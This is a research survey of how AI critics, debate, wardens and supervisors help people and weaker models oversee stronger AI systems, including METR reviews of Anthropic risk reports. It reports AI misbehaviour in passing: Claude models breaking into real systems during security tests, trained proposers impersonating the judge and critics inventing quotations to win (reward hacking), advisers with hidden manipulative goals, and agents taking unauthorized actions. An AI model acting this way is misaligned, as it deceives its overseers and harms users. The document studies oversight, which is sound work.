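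*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed for METR the danger that Anthropic's models might act against their developers' intentions. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal report, which included examples that the company had left out of the public one. These examples led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Their best guess was still that the risk was low, mainly because the models' abilities were limited.

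METR had its widest access from August 12 to October 29, when it received internal training metrics and test scores for unreleased models and interviewed staff. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, explains that these internal scores make it hard to attribute the gains to one sudden jump with no change in the underlying rate of progress, which is a possible reading of the released models alone. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic's progress on well-specified tasks is about twice its earlier rate, although a figure of 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised the team.

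Anthropic knew all of this already, but it found another incident while preparing for an outside reviewer, METR. In July the company had disclosed three incidents in which Claude models broke into real computer systems during security tests, which it had found by searching about 141,000 transcripts. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that this search overlooked a set of transcripts containing a fourth incident. Staff came across the set in August while assembling material for METR. A much wider search, of about 481 million transcripts, found no others as serious.

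The fourth incident was an unforeseen omission. It came out because Anthropic had to gather its records for somebody else, so no critic had to guess that it existed. Requiring a proposer to hand over its complete records could therefore expose some side effects even if the critic never reads everything.

Inside access also lets a critic ask questions. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), written in March, Anthropic supplied the unredacted text, including five passages missing from the public version, and answered more than two dozen questions. A review can sometimes improve the public version of a report, too. In May, after reviewing part of another risk report, METR (2026) expected Anthropic to update the public version as METR's revised review anticipated.

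But a critic may be unable to share the evidence it sees. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative for its November assessment, saying it could help other AI developers move faster. METR could state its main conclusions and describe where the redactions mattered, but couldn't show the evidence behind those conclusions. Brinsa reports that METR acknowledged readers have to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal".

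Some doubt that METR's judgment is independent enough for that. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that it is not, citing METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. Gyges also objects that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has. Still, these ties did not keep METR from contradicting Anthropic on important points in the reviews.

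This case involves one company, which volunteered for review, and one reviewer, METR. It shows that a critic with inside access can expose omissions that the public text would not have revealed. We can't estimate from it how often this happens, because nobody can count the omissions that METR missed or could not see.

### From people to AI critics

The findings about judges probably carry over best to AI, because people will often judge an AI system's plans. They also suggest some easy precautions. Sheth's receivers made mistakes partly because they didn't know how often senders with good news disclose it, and a developer could measure how often an AI proposer does so and tell the judge. The Munich groups rarely abandoned their first preference, so a judge might decide better by reading the critic's objections together with the plan instead of afterwards.

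The behavior of the other participants is a poorer guide to how AI systems would behave. A quarter of Sheth's lone senders disclosed a 2 although hiding it would have earned them more, whether from honesty, caution or confusion. An AI system trained on the same payoffs would probably learn to hide it nearly every time. The Munich students also started out with different knowledge, which copies of one AI model don't have unless somebody gives them different documents. An AI critic assigned to attack a plan resembles the devil's advocate more than the sincere dissenter, but its sincerity may not matter much if a separate judge decides.

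In all of these experiments, someone present already knew the missing fact. Sheth's receivers even knew that it was a number from 1 to 5. Nobody had to discover an unknown side effect, such as the toxicity of a supposedly harmless alga, so the experiments don't show how many unforeseen side effects a critic would find. Measuring that requires many plans with flaws that the experimenter knows about and the critic does not. Recruiting enough people to read them would be expensive, but an AI critic can read thousands.

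## What AI critics find, miss and wrongly report

When researchers plant flaws in documents, how many an AI critic reports depends heavily on the kind of flaw. AI critics are much better at finding errors in the text, such as a wrong copper dose, than at noticing omissions, such as a failure to mention a toxin. A single score that combines both kinds of flaw can hide this difference.

In 2022, Saunders and colleagues found that critiques written by a language model helped people find flaws in summaries. Larger models wrote answers that were harder to criticize, but they were also better critics. In 2024, McAleese and colleagues found a trade-off in critics of AI-written code. Critics that objected more readily caught more real bugs but also reported more imaginary ones. The critics in both studies assisted people, whereas Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward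 Stronger Models*, examine whether a critic helps a weaker AI system judge the work of a stronger one.

### Errors that a judge can check

Their procedure is gentler than the debates in the proofs, because nobody has to defend a position they don't hold:

1. The proposer writes a solution to a problem.
2. The critic, which is the same strong model, reads the solution, decides whether it agrees and explains why.
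3. Both argue for their positions in further speeches.
4. A weaker model, the judge, decides whether the solution is correct.

For comparison, the judge also decides after hearing only the proposer's arguments, an arrangement known as consultancy.

The table gives macro-F1 scores, which average how well the judge recognizes correct solutions and how well it recognizes wrong ones. A perfect judge scores 1. A judge that approved everything would score only 0.38 if 61% of the solutions were right. The scores come from *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), a later account that adds competition mathematics to the original paper's programming problems and visual logic puzzles.

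| Task | Proposer and critic / judge | Solution only | Proposer argues alone | Critic's opening only | Full debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B / 35B | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.85 | 0.83 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B / 20B | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.79 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro / 3 Flash | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| Logic | Opus 4.6 / 4.5 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.76 | 0.77 |
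| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-122B / 35B | 0.64 | 0.54 | 0.71 | 0.69 |
| Mathematics | gpt-oss-120B / 20B | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 0.63 | 0.54 | 0.63 | 0.58 |

On code, a critic raised the stronger Qwen pair's score from 0.69 to 0.83. Debate beat consultancy in five of the eight rows, though in mathematics part of that advantage comes from consultancy's poor results. The gpt-oss judge scored 0.75 when given only the solution, 0.68 after the proposer had argued for it, and 0.75 again in a full debate, so the critic did little more than undo the harm of one-sided advocacy. In the two logic rows and the first code row, the critic gave the judge new information.

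The gains came mainly from rejecting more wrong solutions. In the three pairings that improved in the original paper, the judge approved wrong solutions 7 to 10 percentage points less often and rejected correct ones about as often as before. The critics rarely made up objections. Most of their mistakes were approvals of wrong solutions.

The critic's first statement was enough in the pairings that improved, where judges gave the same verdict with and without the later speeches 94% to 99% of the time. In the holiday debate that Irving and colleagues describe, however, Bob's reply about the expedited passport could decide the outcome. A critic of a program can instead give an input that makes the program fail, and the judge can work through that input without hearing a reply.

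The size of the gain is less certain than its direction. With a simpler prompt for the judge, the improvement on code fell from 14 points to 7. A commenter on the later account objected that macro-F1 might favor debate, because a one-sided argument pushes judges towards approval and macro-F1 is lower when verdicts are lopsided. Elasky and colleagues replied that plain accuracy on code had also risen, by 7.6 points for the stronger Qwen pair, and that all five improvements held up on a statistic that scores random guessing at zero.

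A program's failure on an unusual input resembles an unforeseen omission, since the proposer presumably never thought of that input. But the problem statement specifies what the program must do with every input. Nobody writes such a statement for a reservoir, so a critic of the copper plan has to decide for itself what could count as a failure.

### When the judge defers to the critic

Elasky and colleagues conclude that a critic helps only if it is better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge checks its arguments. The gpt-oss judge often summarized the critic's opinion instead of checking it. Among its correct verdicts on code, it had verified the solution itself in 67% to 82% of cases without a critic, but in only 16% to 31% with one. The original paper covers only five pairings, so the two conditions are a plausible pattern rather than an established law.

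Even judges that benefited from a critic relied heavily on it. For the stronger Qwen pair on code, the judge's recall (the share of solutions of a given kind that it identified correctly) was 0.88 when the critic was right and 0.47 when the critic was wrong. For gpt-oss, it fell from 0.90 to 0.56. Critics tend to go wrong on harder problems, which probably explains some of the drop. But Elasky and colleagues suspect that much of it comes from the judge accepting the critic's claims without checking them, although the prompt told the judge to verify the solution itself. The judge and critic always came from the same model family, so they may share weaknesses.

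Deferring to the critic is especially risky when most of its mistakes are approvals of flawed plans, because a judge that trusts the critic will then be most confident in some of the plans whose flaws it missed.

The researchers hope to train the models with a mixed reward. The proposer and critic would gain or lose when they disagree, get nothing when they agree and are right, and both lose when they agree on a wrong answer. That would give a critic a reason not to approve too easily, provided the trainer can find out that both were wrong. Running a program on good tests will usually show this, but with a reservoir the trainer may not find out until there is a disease outbreak.

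### Noticing what is missing

The simplest test of whether a critic notices omissions gives it both the original text and a copy with parts removed. *AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) showed models a poem, a number sequence or a set of code changes, then a copy with about a tenth of the lines removed, and asked which were missing. The best of the 14 models scored 71 out of 100 on a measure that penalizes both overlooked omissions and false reports. Three of the models also looked for lines that the researchers had added. They scored about 99 on poems and at least 86 on code changes, but did 57% worse on average at finding omissions.

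Fu and colleagues suspect the cause is attention, the mechanism by which a language model relates one piece of text to another. Unlike an added line, a missing line leaves no text for the model to attend to. When they put a placeholder wherever a line was missing, scores rose by 36% on average.

Newer models have solved part of this test. *Croissant Tasks* (2026) reran it with Claude Sonnet 4 (2025), which scored 99 on poems and 100 on number sequences. On code changes it scored 45 or 23, depending on which of two procedures the researchers used to write the testing program. Current models may do better. However, someone reviewing the copper plan has no complete version to compare it with.

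*MissingBench-Verified* (2026) tests vision models on edited pictures without showing them the originals. Each edit removes an essential part of something in the picture, and the model must say whether that part is visible. Nine recent models answered correctly for 40% to 70% of the 452 edited pictures, while people were right 98% of the time. The models' most common mistake was to report that the missing part was clearly visible. They seem to have relied on what such a picture normally contains. A critic could make the same mistake with a plan by assuming that a standard safety check took place because such plans usually include one.

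#### Omissions in medical notes

The most detailed study, *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026), tested whether AI critics catch omissions by AI scribes, which listen to medical consultations and draft the doctor's notes. In three published audits, omissions made up 54% to 86% of the errors in such notes. The study's lead author works for a company that sells this kind of evaluation, and one of the critics tested is the company's own product.

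The researchers checked notes against the transcript, then made copies in which they removed, added or altered one fact. Each critic read the transcript and a note. Eight versions of a simple critic rated notes with added or altered content below the originals 79% to 94% of the time, counting ties as half. They rated notes with omissions below the originals 50% to 63% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance.

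In practice, a critic sees only one note and has no paired version to compare it with. The table shows how often different critics flagged notes with an omission and notes without one.

| Instruction to the critic | Omissions caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Score the note for accuracy and completeness, eight times | 8.3% | 6.5% |
| Say whether it is accurate and complete, eight times | 42.3% | 32.1% |
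| List the transcript's facts, then check each one, in separate steps | 24.6% | 2.7% |
| List the facts and check them, in a single prompt | 36.9% | 6.2% |

Asking a yes-or-no question made the critic object more often without making it much better at telling good notes from bad ones. Telling the critic to look for omissions too had the same effect on a separate set of medical texts, whose errors were all wrong statements rather than omissions. The critic flagged 97% of the faulty texts instead of 88%, but also 73% of the correct ones instead of 53%. The code critics showed the same trade-off between catching more errors and raising more false alarms.

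Listing the facts works better because it replaces "Is anything missing?" with questions such as "Does the note mention the clindamycin allergy?" A physician reviewed ten notes on which the step-by-step method and the best simple critic disagreed, without knowing which critic had said what. The physician sided with the step-by-step method every time, but was also one of the paper's authors.

Even these methods miss most omissions. Suppose one note in ten has a serious omission. In 1,000 notes, the single prompt from the last row would produce 93 objections, about 37 of them justified. About 7% of the remaining notes would still have a serious omission, down from 10% before the check.

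Both methods also failed when a fact missing from one part of the note was mentioned in another. Likewise, a reservoir plan might omit toxins from its list of risks but mention "routine toxin monitoring" in its budget, and a critic that only checks for the word "toxin" could miss the omission.

The simple critics may have missed omissions partly because they had to answer without reasoning first, whereas the single prompt that tells the model to list and check facts left plenty of room for reasoning. Fox and colleagues also gave one of the simple prompts to a Gemini model whose reasoning they couldn't switch off. It caught about 20% of omissions, with a false-alarm rate of 1% to 4%, without being told to make a list. Omissions were still much harder for it to detect than added or altered content.

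Unlike AI critics, people may be no worse at finding omissions than at finding other errors. In an earlier experiment with AI-drafted messages to patients, physicians caught between a quarter and a third of planted omissions, and about the same share of other errors.

### Where the list comes from

The medical task is manageable because the transcript contains every missing fact. If a proposer has withheld a side effect from a plan, a critic could use the proposer's records in the same way, listing every finding in the laboratory logs and checking whether the plan mentions it. If the proposer didn't foresee the side effect, the records may contain no evidence of it, and the critic has to think of possible side effects itself.

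*Judging Is Not Enumerating* (Chen, Chen et al., 2026) suggests that models are bad at this step. In one of its tests, a model sees 15 words and a rule, such as that a word must contain a double letter. It either judges the words one at a time or lists all those that fit. In one model family, scores for judging rose from 0.60 for the smallest model to 0.77 for the largest, while those for listing rose only from 0.26 to 0.48. The model was given all the words, so it didn't even have to think of candidates.

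Reasoning almost completely closed this gap for GPT-5.1, a newer model, because the rule is short and the model can apply it word by word. Reasoning did not reliably help when the task was to write tests for a program. Listing side effects is probably more like writing tests, because no short rule covers everything that can go wrong in a program or a reservoir. A critic might confirm at once, if asked, that copper sulfate can release toxins from algae, yet leave this off its own list.

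A second critic that reviews the list may not fix it. Chen and colleagues planted errors in answer keys and asked models to review the keys. The models flagged keys with wrong additions 30 percentage points more often than clean keys. They flagged keys with omissions only 9 points more often than clean keys, a difference that could be due to chance.

A critic that checks too many facts can flag good work. One critic in the medical study checked about 62 facts per consultation, many of which no doctor would write down, and flagged 99% of the good notes. A critic therefore needs a way to tell serious omissions from trivial ones. Two leading models' ratings of how serious the details were barely matched until the researchers gave the models a written standard. An agency could write such a standard for reservoir plans, along with a list of hazards from past accidents. Any such list written since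 1979 would include toxins from dying algae, and a critic would only have to check whether the plan deals with them.

### What records of everyday use leave out

Companies that use AI to review code can count how many of its comments programmers act on. That count measures useful objections but leaves out the bugs the reviewer missed. Programmers could act on nearly all of a reviewer's comments even if it overlooked most omissions. To measure what it misses, someone has to search the same material independently.

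A companion study to the medical paper did this for three commercial scribes. A panel of checkers confirmed at least one failure in 31% of 565 notes. Reported omissions were far less reliable than other findings. The panel confirmed only 6% of them, compared with 32% of reported wrong doses. The thresholds that had worked for planted omissions did not work on these real notes, so the researchers had to set new ones. A benchmark's false-alarm rate is therefore a poor predictor of the rate in everyday use.

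Chen and colleagues also examined 43,227 scored items from a system already in use, where an AI model had written the answer keys. Omissions in the keys outnumbered wrong additions by about ten to one. AI judges made that count, so it is less reliable than the counts from planted errors. If the judges too overlook omissions, the true ratio could be higher.

### Predicting what an action will do

Side effects lie in the future, so a critic often has to predict them. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) gave 11 leading models 201 office tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. In 15% of runs, and 39% of those with ambiguous instructions, the agent did something nobody had authorized, such as writing to the wrong recipient. Models that completed tasks about equally often differed by up to a factor of 4.7 in how often they did this, so a critic who asks only whether a plan will achieve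 its goal would miss much of the difference.

*Self-Simulation as Knowledge Restatement in LLM Agents* (2026) had an agent in a simulated household imagine the result of each action before taking it, and attributes much of the benefit to the agent's restating what it already knew. The paper suggests the same may be true when a model criticizes its own work. If so, asking a proposer to imagine the consequences of its plan could bring up facts it had neglected, but would do little to reveal dangers it doesn't know about. An agent may also imagine an overly optimistic outcome and act on it.

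A critic could instead learn from what happened after earlier actions. *Software World Models* (2026) trains a model on software changes that the researchers actually ran, to predict which services a new change will disrupt. For reservoirs, the equivalent would be records of past treatments and the illnesses that followed. A critic trained on them might predict that a treatment is dangerous when the proposer does not.

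Accurate predictions still have to affect what the agent does. *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (2026) compares agents that ignore predictions, consider them or must obey them. Some agents broke safety rules even after correct predictions, either because they didn't use the prediction properly or because they followed a safe action with an unsafe one.

### Warning people and stopping agents

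*LLM Wardens* (Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues, 2026) tested a critic that warns people while they talk to an AI adviser. The 120 participants each made four decisions, such as whom to hire or where to invest. In two of the four conversations, the adviser had a hidden goal, for example selling a high-fee fund. In half the experiment, a weaker AI model, the "warden", read the conversation and could send the participant private warnings.

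Manipulative advisers got their way 65.4% of the time without a warden and 30.4% of the time with one. But when the adviser was honest, participants made the appropriate decision 8.6 percentage points less often with a warden present.

Whether the warden is worth using depends on how common manipulation is. In 100 conversations with manipulative advisers, it would prevent about 35 bad decisions, and in 100 with honest advisers it would spoil about nine good ones. If the two kinds of mistake are equally bad, the warden does more good than harm only when at least one adviser in five is manipulative. That threshold may be too high, because some of the "spoiled" decisions were reasonable. For example, people who refused a coding assistant access to a whole folder often offered it the particular files it needed.

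The warden was least effective in hiring, where the 19-point drop could have been due to chance. There it too often flagged honest discussion of the candidates' strengths and weaknesses as manipulation. A judge would want an adviser to discuss both, so these false alarms could discourage disclosure.

A warden looks for signs of manipulation. An adviser hiding a fee may show such signs by steering the conversation away from it, but an adviser that leaves out a side effect because it didn't foresee it shows none.

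*ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) gave the critic more power by letting it replace one of an AI agent's actions per run. The agents worked in the simulated back office of an online shop, issuing refunds, canceling orders and sending emails. Before each irreversible action, the critic saw the record so far, but not whether the run would end well, and could substitute a different action. The researchers then let the agent continue and compared the results with those from letting the original action stand.

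| Supervisor | Stepped in on failing runs | Rise in success on failing runs | False alarms on good runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 59 of 62 | 45.5 points | 2 of 25 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 62 of 62 | 43.5 points | 3 of 25 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 61 of 62 | 35.5 points | 1 of 25 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 62 of 62 | 32.9 points | 8 of 25 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 62 of 62 | 30.6 points | 3 of 25 |

The supervisors intervened in almost every failing run but rescued fewer than half of them. They often detected a problem but chose the wrong remedy or the wrong moment. GPT-6.1 Sol scored much higher, at 45.2 points, when it was shown the whole run afterwards and told that the run had failed. During a run, it tended to intervene early and make the agent read another document, but the agent could still repeat its mistake.

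These detection rates would probably not hold in ordinary use. The researchers had picked failures that the agents made repeatedly, and more than two-thirds of the runs were failing ones. If only 5% of 1,000 runs were heading for failure, a supervisor with DeepSeek's rates would step in on all 50 bad runs and on 114 of the 950 good ones, so 70% of its interventions would be unnecessary. False alarms did little harm in this experiment because the agent usually finished the task anyway, but stopping a reservoir treatment during a bloom could do much more harm.

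Some failures came from things the agent never looked at. In 17 runs, it opened none of the attached images, such as a delivery slip with the true date handwritten on it. Models that reviewed failed runs afterwards repaired these more easily (a gain of 50 points) than runs in which the agent had looked at an image and still gone wrong (28 points). Two of the reviewing models did well even though they could not see images, since they only had to tell the agent to open the file. Similarly, a critic could tell from the log of a reservoir plan that nobody had tested the water for toxins, without knowing whether it contained any.

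## Experiments with debate, questioning and optimized proposers

Most experiments so far have used proposers that were not trained to win the judge's approval. Developers do train AI systems for approval, and this makes the critic's job harder because each round of training makes whatever the judge approved more common, including mistakes the judge did not notice. Researchers call it reward hacking when a system learns to earn rewards by exploiting such mistakes.

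Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, trained a small language model on its own verdicts about its answers to grade-school math problems. The model judged its answers without access to the correct answers, and Zhou deliberately kept its accuracy low by suppressing its reasoning. Training raised the share of answers the judge accepted from 72% to 94%, but the share that were right stayed at about 20%. The judge accepted 65% of the wrong answers before training and 91% afterwards.

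A judge who approves every answer errs only when an answer is wrong, so a more accurate proposer has less room to mislead. When the model could reason before answering, it got 84% of a similar set of problems right, and the gap between approval and accuracy after training was only about 9 points.

Zhou's judge accepted only 1.2% of wrong answers when it had to commit to its own answer before using the proposer's. When it was told to recompute the answer instead, it still accepted 72%. The judge of a reservoir plan could similarly write down the dangers it expects before reading the proposer's list. But Zhou's judge could solve about 93% of the problems on its own, and few judges know that much about reservoirs.

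### Choosing the best of many answers

Training large models is expensive, so the research group Arcadia Alignment used best-of-N selection to imitate it in a 2026 study, *Debate with self-play best-of-N optimization*. A model writes N answers, and the researchers keep the one that the judge scores highest. A larger N optimizes the proposer more strongly for the judge's score.

Suppose a pool holds N answers, ranked from 1 for the judge's least favorite to N for its favorite, and the researchers draw n of them at random, returning each to the pool. The chance that the answer ranked r is the best one drawn is

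P(r) = (r/N)ⁿ − ((r − 1)/N)ⁿ.

The first term is the chance that no drawn answer ranks above r, and the second is the chance that they all rank below it. With 50 answers and 10 draws, the judge's favorite wins 18% of the time, and one of its ten favorites wins 89% of the time. With a single draw, the figures are 2% and 20%. The researchers can therefore use one pool of answers to calculate the effect of more or less selection.

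They compared three procedures:

1. The proposer writes an answer and the judge scores it.
2. A critic attacks the answer before the judge scores it.
3. The proposer also replies to the critic before the judge scores the answer.

For each question, the debaters wrote 50 answers, 50 critiques of each answer and 20 rebuttals to each critique. This produced 50,000 sequences of answer, critique and rebuttal, and cost about $500 per question. For each sequence, the judge estimated the probability that the answer was right. Working backward, the researchers favored rebuttals that raised this probability, then critiques that lowered it, then answers that scored well despite those critiques. They could vary how strongly they selected for each of the three, which let them tell whether a gain came from having a critic at all or from having a strong one.

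An invented example with two reservoir plans and two critiques of each shows how this works:

| Plan | Score without a critic | After critique A | After critique B | Average critique | Strongest critique |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copper, toxin omitted | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Deeper water intake | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.5 |

Without a critic, the copper plan is chosen. Even an average critique is enough to switch the choice to the deeper intake, and the strongest critique only widens the margin.

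#### What the critic changed

The main results come from 28 questions. Ten were programming problems, and the others were visual puzzles and proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. The researchers chose questions that Claude Sonnet 4.6 had answered correctly in at most 60% of attempts. Sonnet played both debaters, and a weaker model, Qwen3.6-35B, was the judge.

On the programming problems, selecting answers to please the judge without a critic raised the proposer's win rate but lowered its accuracy. When a critic took part, more selection raised accuracy, and adding a rebuttal raised it further. On the visual puzzles, selection raised accuracy by about 20 percentage points even without a critic. Trends were similar on another 30 questions, chosen at random from those that Sonnet sometimes got right and sometimes wrong.

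Elasky and colleagues measured verdicts on answers that already existed, while Arcadia measured the accuracy of the answers that the process selected. This difference may explain why Arcadia found a benefit from rebuttals even though Elasky and colleagues found that later speeches hardly changed the judge's verdicts. A judge can score individual answers wrongly and still give correct answers higher scores on average.

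Optimizing the critic as well made no detectable difference to accuracy, though the estimates were too noisy to rule out a small benefit. A follow-up analysis found that extra critiques helped a great deal when the researchers averaged the judge's scores over them. Selecting the most damaging of the same number of critiques added little, except on programming problems with a rebuttal. A developer who can generate ten critiques might therefore do better to average the judge's scores over all ten than to show the judge only the most damaging one.

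A stronger critic did help on five of the ten programming problems, mainly by working through an input on which the program failed. One program had to calculate the average number of random steps needed to visit every point of a star-shaped network. Two critics tested it on a star with two arms, each one step long, for which it returns 6. The weaker critic also calculated 6 and found no counterexample, and the judge gave the program a 59% chance of being right. The stronger critic calculated 4 and declared the program wrong, and the judge's estimate fell to zero.

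The correct answer is 5, because it takes one step to reach the first tip and then four on average to reach the other. The judge therefore reached the right verdict from a wrong calculation. It had to answer with a single word, so it had little chance to check.

In the Lean proofs, adding a critic helped, but adding a rebuttal lowered accuracy and raised the proposer's win rate, presumably because the proposer defended broken proofs persuasively. Letting the proposer think for longer worked better than debate in Lean but worse on the other two kinds of task. A computer can check a Lean proof without a debate, but a proposer's rebuttal could do the same harm where no such check exists, for instance if a contractor gives a fluent but mistaken explanation of why the toxin will break down.

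The researchers warn against drawing broad conclusions from so few questions. Best-of-N selection treats each question separately, so it cannot find a trick that fools the judge on all of them, whereas training can. The researchers switched off the debaters' hidden reasoning to save money, so critics named flaws and then withdrew them, sometimes finding a real one only after the judge had reason to distrust them. Letting the judge reason before its verdict changed little on the programming problems, except that it raised accuracy when there was no critic.

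### Training the proposer and the critic together

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) describes the training at Google DeepMind that Arcadia imitated. It used reinforcement learning, in which a system tries different outputs and learns to repeat those that earn rewards. One Gemini model played both proposer and critic on competition-style math problems, and a weaker Gemini model, which was not updated during training, was the judge. The proposer's reward was the share of the judge's eight votes that it won, and the critic received the rest.

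Without a critic, the proposer learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge or an opponent. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its answers contained such comments, and by 60% of the way, almost all did. Meanwhile, the judge's assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500, and the judge began to accept unjustified steps.

With a critic, these tricks did not develop. Accuracy on new problems peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% for a model that learned from the true answers, so the critic closed about 45% of the gap between those two. The gain in peak accuracy is small, but accuracy also stayed stable with a critic, whereas it declined after the peak without one. This stability matters more in practice, because a developer who lacks the true answers cannot tell when to stop training.

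The critic learned to exploit the judge too. In early trials it wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every time, because the judge favored length. Limits of 50 to 150 words stopped this, but they can also keep a critic from explaining a complicated flaw. A critic could name the toxin in 50 words but might need several hundred to explain why the treatment plant will not remove it.

The critic was instructed to confirm correct solutions, and early in training it often did. By the end, even with the limits, it rarely did and instead quibbled about the wording of problems. When the researchers weakened the judge, the critic invented quotations from the solution. The proposer also learned to ignore its instructions. It was told to give wrong answers but learned to solve the problems, because correct answers won more often.

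When a critic objects to every plan, its objections are useful only if the judge can check them. *RLAC* (2025) describes a way to avoid rewarding a critic for false objections. It trains a proposer and a critic together, and an outside validator checks each failure that the critic names. This made the proposer's text more factual and its code correct more often. In the reservoir example, the validator would be a laboratory that tests the water whenever the critic alleges a toxin.

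Kenton and colleagues disagree with Arcadia about whether the critic needs training. In their preliminary trials, critics that were not trained alongside the proposer worked no better than having no critic. The two groups used different models and tasks, but the more likely reason for the disagreement is that training optimizes the proposer much more strongly than best-of-N selection does. Over many rounds of training, a proposer can discover what a fixed critic overlooks and then exploit it on every question. Arcadia's researchers themselves suggest that an optimized critic might start to help when the proposer is optimized this strongly. A developer who trains the proposer should probably train the critic too.

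In another experiment, the researchers rewarded the critic for convincing the judge of the true verdict. The critic improved only slowly, although the same model readily learned to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones. The researchers suspect the judge was too inconsistent or too hard to persuade. Similarly, a critic could correctly identify a plan's side effect but fail to learn how to convince the judge of it.

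#### Very small models

Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, trained models to play the prover-estimator game, in which the critic, called the estimator, gives probabilities for the proposer's subclaims instead of picking out a flaw. The models debated reading-comprehension questions about long passages, and larger AI models decided whether the final subclaims were true. The estimator learned from its Brier score, the squared difference between its probability and the truth (1 for a true subclaim, 0 for a false one). Lower scores are better, and an estimator that gave every subclaim a 50% probability would score 0.25.

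Neither the estimator nor the prover learned much. The estimator's accuracy remained around 60% with no upward trend, and in a sample debate its probabilities stayed close to 50%. The prover's average reward was mostly negative. Some of its subclaims were barely relevant to the claim they were meant to support, so knowing whether they were true was little help in judging the original answer.

Guan and Hou report that the players converged on degenerate strategies, which either exploited the estimator's weaknesses or conveyed no information. Their measurements fit uninformative strategies better than exploitative ones. The prover's behavior hardly changed during training, so it can't have learned much about exploiting the estimator.

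They attribute the failure to a mismatch between the incentives in the theory and what this kind of training can teach, and argue that scale alone does not explain it. But their main model had only about one billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), which they list as a limitation. Models with three and eight billion parameters did no better, but those are also small, and the largest took four days for 120 rounds of training. The far more capable Gemini model did learn from a debate reward, though in a simpler game.

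The experiment therefore shows that good incentives do not guarantee learning, but it is weak evidence about what a capable model would learn. Guan and Hou also did not measure whether the protocol defeats arguments with deliberately hidden flaws, which is its main purpose.

### Excessive competition between debaters

Competition can change how models argue even without training. *The Hunger Game Debate* (Ma, Ma and colleagues, 2025) put four leading models of the time into group discussions: Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4. In the competitive version, the instructions said that only one proposal could win and that the loser would be removed from the platform. In some runs, a neutral judge commented on the proposals' correctness and clarity after each round.

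The researchers had an AI model rate the answers for boasting, inflammatory language, attacks on other debaters and flattery. The last column of the table combines these ratings, and a higher score means more of these behaviors. Topic drift is the share of cases in which a debater's answers moved measurably away from the question over the rounds.

| Task | Version | Accuracy or factuality | Topic drift | Competition score |
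|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difficult search questions | Ordinary | 0.24 | 14.7% | 0.07 |
| | Competitive | 0.20 | 30.0% | 0.19 |
| | Competitive, neutral judge | 0.10 | 0% | 0.08 |
| Open research questions | Ordinary | 0.28 | 25.4% | 0.25 |
| | Competitive | 0.10 | 17.5% | 1.15 |
| | Competitive, neutral judge | 0.21 | 5.4% | 0.55 |
| Persuasive essays | Ordinary | 0.50 | 14.7% | 0.27 |
| | Competitive | 0.26 | 80.7% | 1.18 |
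| | Competitive, neutral judge | 0.36 | 9.1% | 0.71 |

Boasting increased most, followed by inflammatory language and personal attacks. Flattery stayed rare unless the judge openly favored some debaters over others. The effects were much larger on the two tasks without a single correct answer, and a reservoir plan is more like those tasks. In the essays, most debaters ended up arguing about narrow points instead of the assigned topic. In a debate about a plan, that would leave less room for side effects nobody had mentioned.

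The neutral judge reduced these behaviors on every task, and the factuality of the open-ended answers partly recovered. But accuracy on the search questions fell to 10%. Ma and colleagues suspect that the judge's comments made the debaters converge and discouraged the speculative guesses that hard searches need. A judge who rewards only well-supported points might also suppress early suspicions about a side effect.

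The threat of removal is an extreme instruction, and every debater was proposing its own answer. Like Sheth's experiment, this one is better evidence about rival bidders than about a critic.

### Debates over a hidden text

In another kind of experiment, the debaters have read a text that the judge cannot see. For *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) recruited 19 people, most with competitive debating experience. Two debaters read a science fiction story and argued for different answers to a question about it. They could support their claims with short quotations, which the software marked as genuine. The judge could question them after each round and decided when to end the debate.

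For comparison, some judges questioned a single consultant, who argued for the wrong answer half the time. Judges were right in 84% of 154 debates and 74% of 96 consultancies. The debates were shorter and revealed less of the story (3.5% on average, compared with 5.8%). The comparison is a little uneven because the team added consultancy partway through the experiment.

Consultancy directly tests judge-led questioning. When the consultant was dishonest, judges reached the wrong answer 40% of the time. In 52% of mistaken consultancies, the judge had failed to get key evidence out of a dishonest consultant. Careful questioning sometimes drew such evidence out, but the judge had to guess what the story contained, whereas an opposing debater had read it and could quote the missing passage.

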